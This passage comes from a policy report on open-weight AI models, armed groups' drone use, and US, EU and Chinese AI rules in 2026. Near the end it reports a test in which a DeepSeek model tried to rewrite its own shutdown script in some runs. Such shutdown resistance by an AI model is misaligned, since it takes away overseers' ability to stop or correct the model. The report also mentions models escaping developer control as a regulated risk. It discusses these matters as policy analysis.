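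In four months, an army can issue nets, change procedures or order soldiers to stop posting photographs that reveal where they are, but it is unlikely to be able to choose, buy and install a new defensive system at every base. Even a long warning may not help. The Israeli army began looking for defences against cable-guided drones more than two years after Hezbollah first claimed an FPV attack.

Toner's approach therefore assumes that governments will act promptly on a warning, which Israel did not do. Toner herself doubts that the buffers will always be long enough, especially if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once.

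### Drone defences, parts and intelligence

The safest investments are defences that would help even if AI added nothing. Nets and other physical barriers can stop a drone whether a pilot, a cable or a vision model guides it. Jamming already fails against cable-guided drones, and it will become less useful as guidance software improves. An army that relies mainly on jamming therefore has good reason to add other defences now. Closed models might help design them, but Anthropic says it is not yet clear whether AI can give defenders the advantage in physical security that it sometimes gives them in cybersecurity.

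Controls on drone components address the shortage that a language model is least able to fix, and make its advice less useful. But drone parts are ordinary civilian goods with many sellers. The Islamic State's bombing campaign peaked more than a year after police arrested several people in its supply network. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Small motors and cameras don't create a similar bottleneck. Controls on drone parts are more likely to delay a small cell than to stop the Houthis, who have a sponsor and years of smuggling experience.

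Sharing intelligence is much less burdensome. Boko Haram's training programme stayed hidden until Juelich made it public, although the companies whose chatbots the group used held at least some of the records. A routine channel between AI companies and counterterrorism agencies might have revealed the training earlier. It would have to protect the privacy of ordinary users, whose conversations are in the same logs. It would also miss anyone running a model privately, so agencies would still need captured computers, defectors and informants.

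### Leaving open release alone

People who oppose restricting open release assume that the military gain to armed groups is small and will stay small, and that restrictions would do more harm than they prevent. Glazzard and colleagues' point about scarce counterterrorism money supports this position, as do the benefits of open models.

Open models are cheap to run, but their wider economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of GDP in the long run. They acknowledge that few studies examine open AI models themselves. They report that the software site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, and that the number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America surged.

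Open models also protect privacy and independence. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and it cannot lose access overnight as Fable 5's customers did. The independence is partial because users still depend on someone to publish the next version.

Open models also help security research, because outsiders can study and alter them without the developer's permission. This lets them run the kind of worst-case test that Hadley wants, which would require the company's cooperation if the model were closed.

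These benefits are a strong argument against a general ban, especially since no published evidence shows that an older open model made an armed group's attacks more successful. They are a weak argument against testing, because a few weeks of tests would add little to the cost of training a leading model. Doing neither would also mean relying on armed groups continuing to gain little from the models, and if they began to gain more, the models would already be in circulation.

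### The rules in December 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, federal agencies must design a voluntary review of new models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The review assesses only advanced cyber capabilities. The order does not mention terrorism or open weights, and it rules out using the review to create compulsory licences for publishing models.

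For cyberattacks, the order resembles Toner's approach. It provides for early access by chosen partners, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It contains nothing similar for drones. The government also has stronger powers than this voluntary review. It used them ten days later in its order on Fable 5, but that order worked only because the model was closed.

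Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would test models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
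| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

A power to block models is useful against open weights only before they are published. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to begin. If the lag between open and closed models stays the same, open models will have passed today's best closed ones by then. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, contains nothing specific about open weights or terrorism. The bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this liability probably would not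 cover a terrorist's deliberate use of a model.

Anthropic has sent lawmakers a draft law of its own, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, but only if the harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft would not cover attacks with conventional drones, however many people they killed, although Anthropic had published its warning about drone software a month earlier.

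The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But developers still make many of the important choices, such as when to stop testing, and need not disclose them. Article 53 of the Act excuses developers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category that probably includes the largest open models. Because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to later users.

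Chinese companies make the strongest open models, so China matters most for their supply. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese models the global default and argues for a legal safe harbour for open release in the United States. American and European rules could affect how Chinese companies do business in those markets but could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights under Chinese law.

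The Chinese government has not decided how openly it wants its companies to release AI models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for open source as well as security and control in a July speech. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later, a social media account linked to state television said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that the government could stop open releases, though it is not doing so now.

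DeepSeek has also adopted its own limits. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, under a policy the company published on 3 December, a model approved for its hosted service needs separate approval before the company publishes the weights. That makes sense because people who download weights do not get the host's filters. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and 40% without them. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best closed models and with the strongest open model already available. The comparison with open models could make every release look harmless compared with the previous one.

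In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts discuss whether their countries could cooperate against misuse by non-state groups. An agreement between the two countries could cover most leading developers, but it would leave out those elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and the makers of Falcon3 in Abu Dhabi.

China's proposed controls would not keep armed groups away from Chinese AI, because the controls exempt access through websites, apps and other online services. Boko Haram's members used one such service, DeepSeek's hosted chatbot. If China did stop open releases, groups that wanted a private model could keep using the ones already published. Those models would fall further behind the frontier each month unless developers in other countries released newer open ones.
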